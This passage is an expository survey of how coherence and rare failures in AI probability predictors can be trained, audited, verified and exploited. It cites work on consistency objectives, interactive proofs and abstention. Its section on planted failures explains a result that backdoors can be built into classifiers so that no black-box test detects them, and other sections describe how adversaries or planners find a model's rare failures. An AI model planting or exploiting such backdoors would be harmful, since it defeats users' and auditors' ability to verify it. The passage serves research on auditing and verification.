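Each answer is now the total weight of the worlds in which the label is true, so the answers for one photograph come from a single distribution, as with the stored-worlds predictor. Rescaling can take a lot of computation because it requires the total weight of all permitted worlds. The layer computes this sum quickly by representing the rules as a circuit, but for some rules the circuit is too large to be practical.

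For a language model, the designer would have to list the rules in advance and translate each question into formal statements. If the translation treats "the factory will close" and "the factory will stay open" as unrelated statements, the layer would accept a probability of 0.7 for each, because none of the rules it enforces forbids this.

Even with a perfect translation, the layer would make answers coherent only within a single input. A reworded prompt is a different input and can produce a different distribution, so the model from the two-author example could still contradict itself between styles. According to Dragonevskiy, in 2024 Calanzone and colleagues instead put a fixed set of facts and rules into a training loss. A loss is easier to apply to ordinary text, but it discourages violations without ruling them out.

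### Consistency as a training objective

Some recent proposals make consistency a general aim of training instead of listing laws one by one. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewards a language model when its description of its own behaviour matches what it does. In one experiment, a model learned to simulate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For 50 of the coins, it also learned to state that probability.

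The researchers then took 40 of the other coins and rewarded the model for stating probabilities that made its own simulated flips likely. They tested it on the last ten, for which it had never learned to state a probability. Agreement between the stated probabilities and the simulated flips, measured by $R^2$, rose from 0.24 to 0.64. An $R^2$ of 1 is an exact match, and 0 is no better than stating the average for every coin. Training on the true probabilities of the 40 coins gave nearly the same result, 0.62.

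Stating a probability and simulating flips are two ways of eliciting the same number, so this is evidence that training can make two formats agree on new cases. But the new cases were ten more coins of the same kind. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the probabilities of related statements are consistent. A model that gave heads a probability of 0.7 and tails 0.5 would receive no penalty, because the training questions are only about heads.

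LawZero, an AI safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a more ambitious proposal called Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a Predictor that estimates how likely statements in ordinary language are, given a fixed dataset. Its target is the Bayesian posterior $P_n$, the probabilities that result from updating a broad prior on the $n$ records in the dataset. The training objective $J$ must satisfy

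$$J(P_n)=0,\qquad J(Q)>0\ \text{ for every other predictor } Q.$$

The posterior is a single distribution, so a Predictor with a loss of zero would be coherent on every permitted question.

The design also addresses disagreement between authors. It records most text as "this author wrote that X" and treats "X is true" as a separate, unobserved statement that may help explain what people wrote. In the two-author example, a document's style would be evidence about who wrote it, and a question about X would have one answer. Bengio and colleagues expect quick direct answers to harder questions to be "potentially incoherent", so for these a second component suggests intermediate statements and the Predictor averages over them.

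These claims describe a design, and the evidence for them is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues state what the objective must achieve without committing to a particular formula, and they don't provide a finished algorithm for turning raw text into the required records. They also say that a future implementation should test their assumptions about how the Predictor will interpret language. Potash built his test of the law of total probability with Scientist AI in mind, but the models he tested were not trained the way Scientist AI proposes, so his results are only a baseline.

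A loss of exactly zero would give a worst-case guarantee, but a small loss might not. For example, a weighted average of squared distances from the posterior would meet the requirement if every question had a positive weight, but a large error on a question with a tiny weight would barely raise the average. Bengio and colleagues consider the exact posterior intractable in general, so some loss will remain.

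Their argument for accuracy therefore assumes that, as training continues, the Predictor comes close to the posterior on nearly all the questions users ask. If so, it will rarely be overconfident, for example by giving a statement a probability above 0.95 when the posterior gives it less than 0.90. This is an average-case guarantee over users' questions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that any Predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on rare questions, and they exclude adversarial questions from their argument.

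## Can coherence be verified without trusting the average?

A developer who has repaired a model will want to know how often it is still incoherent. The simplest check is to draw linked sets at random, put them to the model, and count a failure whenever the arbitrage profit exceeds some threshold, such as 0.01. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent checks all come out clean is

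$$(1-p)^n\le e^{-pn}.$$

If the failure rate is $3/n$, the probability that $n$ independent checks all pass is about 5%. So if all $n$ checks pass, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most $3/n$.

After 3,000 clean checks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures. The checks don't measure how severe these failures would be, because none appeared in the sample, so each could have an arbitrage profit of 1. To lower the limit to one failure in a million uses, the developer would need three million clean checks.

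The rule assumes that the checks come from the same question distribution as the uses and are new to the model. If a developer finds ten failures, trains on them and reruns the same 3,000 checks, a clean result no longer supports the 0.1% limit.

### Auditing the developer's tests

Outsiders may not trust the developer's results, and may not want to run thousands of checks themselves. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how an auditor can verify those results while repeating only a small part of the work.

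Suppose an auditor wants to know a failure rate to within about 0.01. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,000 linked sets are enough. The auditor collects the sets, and the developer runs the model on all of them and reports which ones failed. The auditor then picks 300 at random and reruns them. If the reported rate for the 18,000 sets is off by 0.01 or more, at least 1% of the individual reports are false, and the auditor has a 95% chance of catching at least one. This applies the $3/n$ rule to false reports. The check works only if the developer commits to the reports before learning which sets the auditor will rerun.

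For a precision of $g$, the auditor reruns on the order of $1/g$ cases instead of $1/g^2$. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can reduce the number of reruns by more than a constant factor below this. They also prove that the auditor still has to collect about $1/g^2$ real cases. The auditor can skip this collection if both sides accept questions from a public generator, with a lottery draw fixing the random choices.

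Generated questions weaken the guarantee, though. If the total variation distance between generated and real questions is 0.01, the overall failure rate can shift by at most 0.01, but for a topic that makes up 5% of the generated questions, their bound allows the failure rate within the topic to be off by 0.5. Such a certificate also still covers only an average. They note that certifying how often a model's prediction changes under random perturbations does not show that the prediction holds under every permitted perturbation.

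### Failures too rare to sample

A model with a failure rate of one in a hundred million will pass almost any random test of practical size. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate such rates with too few random samples to measure them directly. They used very small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and asked how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion samples and picked tokens with rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

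One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution $q$ in which the event is more common, and corrects for this by giving each occurrence a weight of $p(x)/q(x)$. Suppose a failure happens exactly when the input starts with a certain word, which has probability one in a million. If we instead put that word first in half of the samples, those samples fail, each with a weight of 0.000002, and the average is the correct 0.000001. The hard part is finding a distribution that makes failures common. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find tokens that push it towards the target. If the search finds no failing input, the estimate is zero.

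The other approach doesn't need a failing input. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. This turns 65,536 inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. The method assumes the two parts are independent. Importance sampling did better than this approach in the experiments, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the second approach because it might still work when nobody can find a failure.

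Scoring these estimates is also tricky. For a true rate $r$ and an estimate $\hat r$, Wu and Hilton used the loss

$$\frac{r}{\hat r}-\ln\frac{r}{\hat r}-1.$$

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, while an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. They avoided the infinities by adjusting each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true rates, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace the loss with

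$$\int_r^{\hat r}\frac{t-r}{(t+\epsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

A small positive $\epsilon$ keeps this finite when the estimate is zero. An $\alpha$ above 1.5 penalises underestimates more than overestimates. Setting $\alpha=2$ and $\epsilon=0$ gives the older loss.

They also propose a new estimator that works in stages. It starts from typical activations, keeps the ones closest to producing the target token, generates variations on them, and repeats. If one in ten is kept at each of nine stages, the estimate is $10^{-9}$. When the loss treated errors in both directions about equally, the new estimator beat the method of recombining activations on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that someone auditing for catastrophic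 failures might prefer.

Both papers assume a fixed input distribution. Wu and Hilton's experiments draw each token independently, which produces strings of random hexadecimal characters or random English words that don't look like real questions. To estimate rates of incoherence, we would also have to specify a distribution over linked sets and replace the target token with a violation above some threshold.

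An adversary chooses inputs rather than drawing them from the distribution. There are about $10^{24}$ strings of 20 hexadecimal characters, so a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ leaves about $10^{15}$ strings on which the model fails. Even if the estimated failure rate is exactly right, an adversary who knows one of those strings can make the model fail every time.

### Planted failures

A cleverer test can't, in general, find those strings if it can only query the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that for any classifier, someone could produce a second version with planted failures that no efficient black-box test can tell from the original. Even a tester who can query both versions can't feasibly find an input on which they differ. Yet someone with a secret key can change the second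 version's answer to any input by altering that input slightly.

Suppose a classifier answers "yes" to a statement and "no" to its negation. The key holder can change one of the two answers, which allows an arbitrage profit of 0.5. Any efficient black-box test that passes the original classifier with 95% probability also passes the altered version with almost the same probability, so no test of this kind can certify worst-case coherence. The $3/n$ rule still holds because random questions almost never contain the planted changes.

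The theorem requires secure digital signatures, which exist if and only if one-way functions exist. No one has proved or disproved that one-way functions exist, and the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis are too slow to rule them out.

The theorem doesn't imply that ordinary training produces failures like these. Its general version also doesn't apply to an auditor who can read the model's code, although Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for some simple networks whose weights the auditor can see.

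### Answers that come with a proof

If no test can verify the whole model, a user might ask for evidence about the one answer they received. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to answer a question and then prove to a fixed checking program that the answer is right.

Their experiment used greatest common divisors. Suppose the model says the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. It can give the equation $53=1\times212-1\times159$ as proof. The checker confirms that 53 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can exceed 53. A false answer has no such proof. An answer of 106 fails because 106 doesn't divide 159, and an answer of 1 fails because every whole-number combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

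In general, the checker may question the prover and use randomness. It must satisfy soundness: for every question and every wrong answer, no prover can make it accept with probability above some small $\delta$. This holds however the model was trained and whoever chose the question. The model's own success is only an average, since Amit and colleagues require it to give a correct answer and prove it with high probability over *random* questions.

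Suppose $\delta$ is one in a billion and users ask a million linked sets of three questions each. The checker then accepts at most 0.003 wrong answers in expectation, even if an adversary picks every question. Random testing with 3,000 checks and no failures still allowed up to 1,000 failures, and that limit held only for questions from the tested distribution. An adversary can still look for questions on which the model can't produce a proof, but these lead to refusals, as with the errorless algorithms that may output "don't know".

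The later version of the paper, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025), describes two training methods. In one, the model imitates transcripts of conversations in which the checker accepted. In the other, it tries to convince the checker and learns from the verdicts. Neither can damage soundness, because training doesn't change the checker.

It is hard to find a checker for probability judgments. Many mathematical statements have one, but nothing a model writes today can prove that it will rain tomorrow, or that 0.7 is the right probability of rain. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) train the checker too, for tasks such as deciding whether code meets a description in ordinary language. They distinguish a checker with a low expected loss from one with a low worst-case loss, and would prefer the second where safety matters. But a checker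 trained on examples can be tested only on examples, so without a separate proof of its soundness, we still have to trust an average.

Using a second language model as the checker has the same weakness. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model defends an answer while another challenges it, and the system abstains when the outcome is uncertain. A follow-up, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), reports that answers accepted without revision were more accurate for some tasks and pairs of models but not for others.

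The follow-up also considers a person who does the checking and sometimes makes mistakes. In one example, a conference schedule is supposed to have no conflicts. If the schedule violates one of its 100 requirements, a random check finds the problem 1% of the time, and 300 checks have about a 5% chance of missing it. If the schedule is fine but each check has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, because the model answers badly or the person slips, all 300 checks succeed only 74% of the time, so about a quarter of good schedules are rejected. Adding more checks therefore catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones.

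### Proving that all the answers fit together

In principle, someone could prove that a forecaster's probabilities are coherent without knowing what will happen, because a proof of coherence, unlike a proof that a single answer is correct, doesn't need a right answer to check against.

Suppose a model gives flu a probability of 0.5 for a patient with a fever and 0.1 for one without. It also gives fever a probability of 0.8 if the patient has flu and 0.2 otherwise. Each number looks sensible, but no joint distribution produces all four. For two values $x_1,x_2$ of one variable and two values $y_1,y_2$ of the other, coherence requires

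$$\frac{P(x_1\mid y_1)}{P(x_2\mid y_1)}\cdot\frac{P(x_2\mid y_2)}{P(x_1\mid y_2)}=\frac{P(y_1\mid x_1)}{P(y_2\mid x_1)}\cdot\frac{P(y_2\mid x_2)}{P(y_1\mid x_2)}.$$

Here the left side is $1\times9=9$ and the right side is $4\times4=16$.

If no probability is zero, these four-point checks are enough. Emerson (2026) shows in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions* that we can fix one pair $(x_0,y_0)$ and compare it with every other pair. But if $x$ and $y$ each consist of 20 yes-or-no facts, there are about a trillion pairs, and the model computes its answers from a compact circuit instead of a table. Emerson proves that deciding whether two such circuits fit a joint distribution is co-NP-complete. Four values that fail the check are a short proof of incoherence, but coherence probably has no short proof. For a short list of judgments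 about logical formulas, coherence has a short proof and incoherence probably doesn't.

The hardness result concerns exact coherence. In Emerson's construction, with 20 facts a side, the contradiction can be a single probability raised from about one in a million to two in a million.

When probabilities can be zero, a contradiction may appear only along a longer loop of conditional probabilities. Emerson repeats an example with three values on each side in which every four-point check passes, but a product of six ratios is ⅛ when it should be 1. The loops can be exponentially long, and checking coherence becomes PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The developer can't always prove coherence by supplying the joint distribution either, because under a standard assumption, some pairs of small circuits are coherent even though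 no small circuit computes their joint distribution.

He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) show that an auditor who can only ask a language model whether small groups of facts are consistent needs exponentially many queries in the worst case to verify a whole collection. They offer a faster method for practical use, which repeatedly divides the collection to find the smallest groups of facts that contradict each other.

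A conversation with a powerful prover can get around the lack of short proofs. By a theorem of Adi Shamir, every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time checker. A technique called sum-check shows how this is possible. Suppose a developer claims that the weights of all the worlds built from 300 facts sum to $H$. Nobody can add up that many weights one by one. If the weight is a polynomial $g$ of low degree in each fact, the checker can proceed one fact at a time, working modulo a large prime:

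1. The developer sends a polynomial $g_1(t)$, supposedly the total weight with the first fact set to $t$. The checker confirms that $g_1(0)+g_1(1)=H$.
2. The checker picks a random number $r_1$ and asks the developer to justify the value $g_1(r_1)$ in the same way, using the second fact.
3. After 300 rounds, only one value is left, $g(r_1,\dots,r_{300})$, and the checker computes it directly.

If $H$ is wrong, the developer has to send a wrong polynomial in the first round. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so the random number is almost certainly a point where they differ, and the developer then has another false claim to defend. With a prime of 100 digits, the chance of getting through all 300 rounds with a false total is less than $10^{-96}$.

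Orr Paradise, Oliver Richardson, Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser designed an interactive proof for coherence in *How to Verify Probabilistic Consistency of Predictive Models* (2026). As Couteau and colleagues describe it, a polynomial-time checker receives a model's conditional probabilities as circuits and verifies that they are approximately consistent with some joint distribution. The proof is an "interactive PCP", in which the prover first commits to a long written proof and then answers the checker's questions. The checker reads only a few places in the written proof. Unlike an audit, this method doesn't rely on a sample from one question distribution.

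How much this rules out depends on what "approximately" means. If the tolerance weights each piece of evidence by its probability under the joint distribution, a large violation could remain on evidence that is nearly impossible under that distribution. Such a proof also establishes only coherence, so the forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% would pass.

Producing the proof may also take a lot of computation. If a developer could always prove exact coherence in polynomial time from the circuits alone, the developer's program and the checker together would solve a co-NP-complete problem. The proof may be easier to produce if the developer built the model around a known distribution. For the predictor that stores worlds, the list of worlds is already a proof. For a language model, someone would first have to specify which prompts count as questions about which events.

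### Refusing unfamiliar questions

The remaining option is to let the model decline questions that its training doesn't settle. In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Tauman Kalai, Yael Tauman Kalai and Omar Montasser showed how to do this when an adversary picks the test questions. The adversary may have unlimited computing power and know everything about the learner.

The learner gets $n$ training questions with their answers and a batch of test questions without answers. It assumes the right answers follow some rule in a known class. First it finds a rule $h$ in the class that fits the training data. Then it looks for another rule in the class that agrees with $h$ on every training question but disagrees on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test batch. Both rules fit the training data equally well, so the learner can't determine which is right and declines to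 answer the test questions on which they disagree. It repeats the search on the remaining questions until no such rule is left.

The true rule is in the class and fits the training data. When the search stops, the true rule can therefore disagree with $h$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, which limits the wrong answers to that share. The proof makes no assumption about where the test questions came from.

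The learner pays for this with refusals. Each round removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. In each one, the two rules agree on all $n$ training questions, so they probably disagree on only about $d/n$ of ordinary questions, where $d$ measures how rich the class is. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner refuses at most about $d/(n\varepsilon)$ of ordinary questions. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives

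$$\varepsilon\approx\sqrt{d/n}.$$

With $d=10$ and 100,000 training questions, that is about 1% wrong answers on the test batch and 1% refusals on ordinary questions. If the test questions were guaranteed to be ordinary, the same data would allow an error rate of about 0.01% with no refusals. Halving both 1% figures would take four times as much data.

The learner may refuse all unfamiliar questions. If the total variation distance between the new questions and the old ones is 0.03, the learner refuses at most about 4% of the new ones. In the earlier example of statement pairs that mix topics, the distance was 0.99, so the limit is useless.

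The error rate is also a share of all the questions asked, including the refused ones. At a rate of 1%, the learner could refuse 980 questions in a batch of 1,000 and get 10 of the other 20 wrong. If the batch consists of linked sets of three true-or-false questions, up to 3% of the sets could then contain a wrong answer. The answers given in the other sets are all true, and therefore coherent. The error rate is still an average, but it is taken over the questions that the adversary chose.

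Applying this to a language model would require a class of rules that is small enough to give a useful bound but still contains the right answers to open-ended questions. Nobody has identified such a class. The learner must also see the whole batch before answering anything, whereas chatbot users expect a reply to each question as they ask it.

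## What does incoherence on rare questions cost?

A contradiction on a rare question does almost no harm if the question comes up only by chance. It becomes harmful when the system is led to that question repeatedly, which can happen through an opponent or through the system's own search for the best plan or the most useful data.

### Losses that nobody collects

By de Finetti's theorem, incoherent prices allow a sure loss, but the loss happens only if someone places the right bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the agent may never meet a clever bookmaker, or may refuse to bet. If a bookmaker took the opposite side of every bet, the agent would have a sure gain. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech Book" and points out that it seems to cancel the argument from the Dutch Book, the set of bets that guarantees a loss. He responds by assuming that agents accept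 any bet they consider fair or better. A coherent agent would then also accept a sure gain when someone offers it, so incoherence would lose that apparent advantage.

Another defence of coherence treats the loss as a symptom of incoherence, which Frank Ramsey and de Finetti both saw as a kind of inconsistency. Consider two tickets, one that pays a dollar if a statement is true and one that pays a dollar if it is false. Someone who gives 0.2 to the statement and 0.2 to its negation values the pair at 40 cents, although together the tickets are certain to pay a dollar. That seems wrong even if nobody trades.

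This defence is less convincing when the contradiction is hard to see. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage considered a person who has to bet on a distant digit of π. Full coherence requires the person to compute the digit, even if that costs more than the prize. Suppose the person can buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays \$1 if the digit is a 7. Someone who knows the digit gains 90 cents a tenth of the time, by buying, and 10 cents the rest of the time, by selling, for an average of 18 cents. If the computation costs more than that, it makes sense to remain incoherent.

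Ian Hacking proposed in the same year that we judge limited reasoners against the possibilities they haven't yet ruled out, instead of against everything that logic implies. By this standard, a 24% probability that 7614829 is prime is coherent until someone finds its factors. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, ask what would still distinguish coherent from incoherent judgments if each reasoner decides what is possible. A reasoner who hasn't noticed that two statements exclude each other could give each a probability of 0.8 and still count as coherent. Logical induction avoids this problem by fixing the traders' computing power instead of letting the reasoner choose it.

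### Rates of incoherence

Seidenfeld and his co-authors prefer to keep the strict standard and measure how far someone falls short of it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, divide the sure loss by the amount that one side has to set aside to cover its bets. Take the prices of 0.2 for a statement and 0.2 for its negation. A gambler buys a \$1 ticket on each, pays \$0.40 and collects \$1, for a sure profit of \$0.60. The rate depends on whose money we count, adding up the amounts for the two bets:

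| Viewpoint | Amount set aside | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker, who could lose \$0.80 on each ticket | \$1.60 | 0.375 |
| Gambler, who could lose \$0.20 on each ticket | \$0.40 | 1.5 |
| Neutral, counting the full stakes | \$2.00 | 0.3 |

The neutral rate is the arbitrage profit. Seidenfeld and colleagues use it for uncertainty about mathematics, where the other two rates can jump. Suppose a bookmaker prices "7614829 is composite" at 0.9999. The statement is true, so a bookmaker who sells a ticket is sure to lose the full amount it can lose, and its rate of loss is 100%. The rate would also be 100% at a price of 0.76. The neutral rate is 0.0001 at the first price and 0.24 at the second.

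A reasoner who is already incoherent can still use Bayes' rule. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and a bookmaker gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, which sum to 0.8 instead of 1. A customer asks for the probability of the third event given that the second doesn't happen. By a theorem of Seidenfeld and colleagues, any answer from 0.375 to 0.625 avoids raising the bookmaker's rate of loss. Bayes' rule gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5, which is inside that range.

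They also show that repeated updating can remove the incoherence. A square drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, covers 2/π of the circle's area, so the share of random points in the circle that land in the square is evidence about π. After $10^{16}$ points, the probability that the sixth decimal of π is 2 exceeds 0.999. Any probability below 1 for this true statement is still incoherent, but the neutral rate goes to zero as the points accumulate. This is an impractical way to find a digit of π, but it shows that someone can start with incoherent probabilities and still learn a mathematical fact from the output of a computation.

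*Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) extends a Dutch book argument about updating so that it covers agents who start out incoherent.

### Is it better to be slightly less incoherent?

De Bona and Staffel (2017) argue in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that a system that can't reach perfect coherence still benefits from getting closer to it. Any step straight towards the nearest coherent list lowers the total error in every possible world, just as the full correction described earlier does. If the two answers of 0.2 rise to 0.21, the total squared error falls from 0.68 to 0.6682 whether the statement is true or false. The full correction, to 0.5 and 0.5, lowers it to 0.5. The arbitrage profit falls from 0.3 to 0.29 after the small step and to 0 after the full correction.

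The guarantee covers only this path. A list can be less incoherent than another and still be less accurate in some worlds.

Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, objects that a smaller sure loss doesn't make probabilities more useful for decisions. In his example, Joshua knows that a coin lands heads 20% of the time, but gives 0.2 to heads and 0.2 to tails. He has to choose between two options:

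| Option | Heads | Tails | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If Joshua decides by his probability for heads, he picks G whenever that probability is below ⅓, so at 0.2 he chooses correctly. Moving both answers to 0.5 removes the Dutch book but makes him pick F, which costs him 0.8 on average. If he decides by his probability for tails, he picks G only when that probability exceeds ⅔, so he picks F both before and after the repair. Joshua should instead move towards 0.2 and 0.8, which his evidence supports.

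Konek proposes measuring practical value by how well probabilities guide choices, and shows that if this measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some way of approaching coherence is guaranteed to improve both. But the example shows that repairing a model by moving its answers to the nearest coherent numbers may make them worse for the decision at hand.

### Declining to bet

A person who suspects a trap can refuse to bet. Scientists give a similar reply to Dutch book arguments, saying that they "don't bet". In *Hypothesis Testing, "Dutch Book" Arguments, and Risk*, Malinsky describes this reply as one reason such arguments have rarely changed scientists' statistical methods.

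A less drastic defence is to quote a lower price for buying than for selling, as Seidenfeld and colleagues allow. If a bookmaker buys at $s$ below its stated probability and sells at $s$ above it, a bettor's guaranteed profit per unit staked falls from $V$ to $V-s$. A margin of $s=V$ is therefore just enough to remove the Dutch book.

This protection requires a large margin even when contradictions are rare. The earlier model has an arbitrage profit of 0.3 on one linked set in a million. Because it can't identify that set, it needs a margin of 0.3 on all of them, even though its average violation is tiny. It would then quote prices of 0.2 and 0.8 for an event to which it assigns a probability of 0.5.

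Many deployed systems can't refuse a request or add a margin. For example, an insurer's website may use a model to price any policy a customer describes, or a program may have to accept or reject every application. The insurer's customer sees the price before deciding what to buy and how often. Philosophers call this forced betting, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that incoherent odds are a mistake if the agent must bet and the opponent plays optimally to win. It adds that the beliefs behind the odds may still be reasonable. If someone has no idea whether a mathematical claim is true, a guess of 0 or 1 may be coherent, while ½ is certainly incoherent. Yet ½ seems more reasonable, and its squared error is 0.25, compared with an average of 0.5 for guessing 0 or 1 blindly.

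### The same contradiction, met once or a million times

Suppose a predictor gives 0.2 to a statement and 0.2 to its negation on one linked set in a million, and is coherent on all the others. It must accept bets with a total stake of \$1 at its stated prices. One bettor receives linked sets at random and makes the bet with the largest guaranteed profit on each, if one exists. A second bettor has found the incoherent set and bets on it every time.

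| | Random sets | The worst set every time |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per set | \$0.0000003 | \$0.30 |
| Expected loss over a million sets | \$0.30 | \$300,000 |

The predictor and the size of the stake are the same in both columns.

The second bettor first has to find the bad set, which takes a million random draws on average. If each draw costs a tenth of a cent, the search costs about \$1,000, and the bettor recovers it after roughly 3,300 bets. The search is unprofitable if the operator notices the losses and fixes the contradiction before then. But fixing the contradiction in one wording may leave it in another, and a bettor who learns which kinds of questions produce contradictions can find the next one more cheaply.

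### When a system finds its own worst questions

A system that breaks a question into parts can generate unusual questions even when the original is ordinary. To estimate the chance that a ten-step project succeeds, it might ask a model for the probability that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, then multiply the answers. If the correct probability is 0.9 for every step but the model gives 0.95, the estimate will be 60% instead of 35%. A question about the tenth step given that the first nine succeeded may be rare in the training data, so a bound on the average violation over ordinary questions doesn't cover it.

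Rare failures also accumulate across the parts of a question. If 1% of parts get a badly wrong answer, independently of one another, 18% of twenty-part questions contain at least one such answer. Potash's tests showed that answering directly isn't always safer.

A planner creates a more serious problem because it selects for errors, as an adversary would, even without any intent to cause harm. Suppose it uses a model to estimate each of a million plans' chance of success, then chooses the plan with the highest estimate. No plan has a true chance above 0.6. The model is right about every plan except one, to which it gives 0.95 when the true chance is 0.1. Its average error is less than 0.000001, but the planner chooses the bad plan every time.

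Small errors everywhere have a similar effect, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. If 1,000 plans are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest estimate is about 0.16 too high on average.

A contradiction between the model's answers can expose the error. Suppose the model gives the bad plan a 0.95 chance of success but, when the planner also asks how likely it is to fail, gives 0.7. The two answers sum to 1.65 instead of 1. A cautious planner could use the lower implied chance of success, 0.3, and would then drop the plan. This doesn't help if both answers are wrong but consistent, so coherence alone doesn't protect a planner. A quantilizer limits the damage differently, by picking at random from the top plans. If it picks from the top 1% of the million plans, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing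 the bad one.

### Probabilities before and after an update

Some systems use their probabilities to decide what to learn next. To do this, they have to predict how new data will change their answers, and these predictions can be incoherent even if the answers at any one moment are coherent. In 2024 Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested language models for this kind of incoherence and found that as the models take in new examples from the prompt, their predictions depart from the pattern that coherence requires.

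Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, give a general definition. Fix a history $h$ (the data so far), a target $Y$ to predict and a block of new data $Z$. The model is coherent for this combination if its current prediction equals the average of its future predictions, weighted by its own probabilities for the new data:

$$P(Y;h)=\sum_z P(z;h)\,P(Y;h\text{ updated on }z).$$

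For example, a model might estimate that a patient has a 30% chance of having a disease and a 40% chance of testing positive. Its estimate of the chance of disease would become 60% after a positive test and 20% after a negative one. Coherence requires the average of these later estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, to equal the original 0.30, but it is $0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.2=0.36$. This condition applies to each patient and test separately, so a model can satisfy it in one case and violate it in another.

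A bettor can profit from the difference. Before the test, the bettor buys a ticket from the model for \$0.30 that pays \$1 if the disease is present. The bettor also sells the model, at its valuation of \$0.36, a contract that pays the ticket's price after the test. After the test, the bettor sells the ticket back at its new price and uses the money to pay out the contract. The bettor keeps \$0.06 whatever the result.

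If the model must always have enough money to cover the contracts it has sold, this limits the size of the bets. Reason and colleagues prove that the largest share of the model's initial wealth that a bettor can be certain to win is

$$\frac{D}{1+D},$$

where $D$ is the total variation distance between the current prediction and the average future one. In the example $D=0.06$, so the largest sure loss is about 5.7%.

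The same difference can distort decisions even when there is no bettor. A standard way to choose a test is to pick the one expected to reduce uncertainty the most. Textbooks give several formulas for this reduction, which agree when the model is coherent. One subtracts the expected uncertainty after the test from the uncertainty of the current prediction. Another subtracts it from the uncertainty of the average future prediction. For the patient, with uncertainty measured as entropy using natural logarithms, the first formula gives 0.041 and the second gives 0.084. If both formulas gave 0.06 for some other test, that test would rank higher under the first formula and lower under the second.

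Reason and colleagues measured how often the two formulas selected different data, using eight kinds of approximate model on 1,000 artificial classification tasks. The selections differed in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model, and the first formula led to worse predictions on average. A third formula, which averages how far each future prediction is from the current one, differed from the second in 1% to 20% of decisions. With an exact Bayesian model, which is coherent, the formulas never selected different data.

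In a simpler experiment, a linear regression model that ignored the correlations between its parameters began with 25 data points and chose 100 more, one at a time. With the first formula, it optimised over its own incoherent estimates and ended up with worse data than random selection would have given it. With the second, it did almost as well as an exact Bayesian model.

The harm from a wrong choice depended mainly on how accurate the model already was, not on the size of the incoherence. Reason and colleagues measure the incoherence as the square of the average shift in a model's prediction divided by the variance of that shift across possible data. For the patient, this ratio is about 0.09. Models with higher ratios tended to have more distorted scores for the candidate data, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but the ratio was uncorrelated with the harm from each disagreement between the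 formulas.

Two of the eight models were about equally incoherent. For one, a neural network with approximate Bayesian weights, the formulas disagreed in 80% of decisions, and each disagreement raised the log loss by 0.030 on average. For the other, a transformer trained to make predictions from a set of examples, they disagreed in 26% of decisions, and each disagreement raised the log loss by 0.0035 on average. The average increase per decision was therefore about 26 times larger for the first model.
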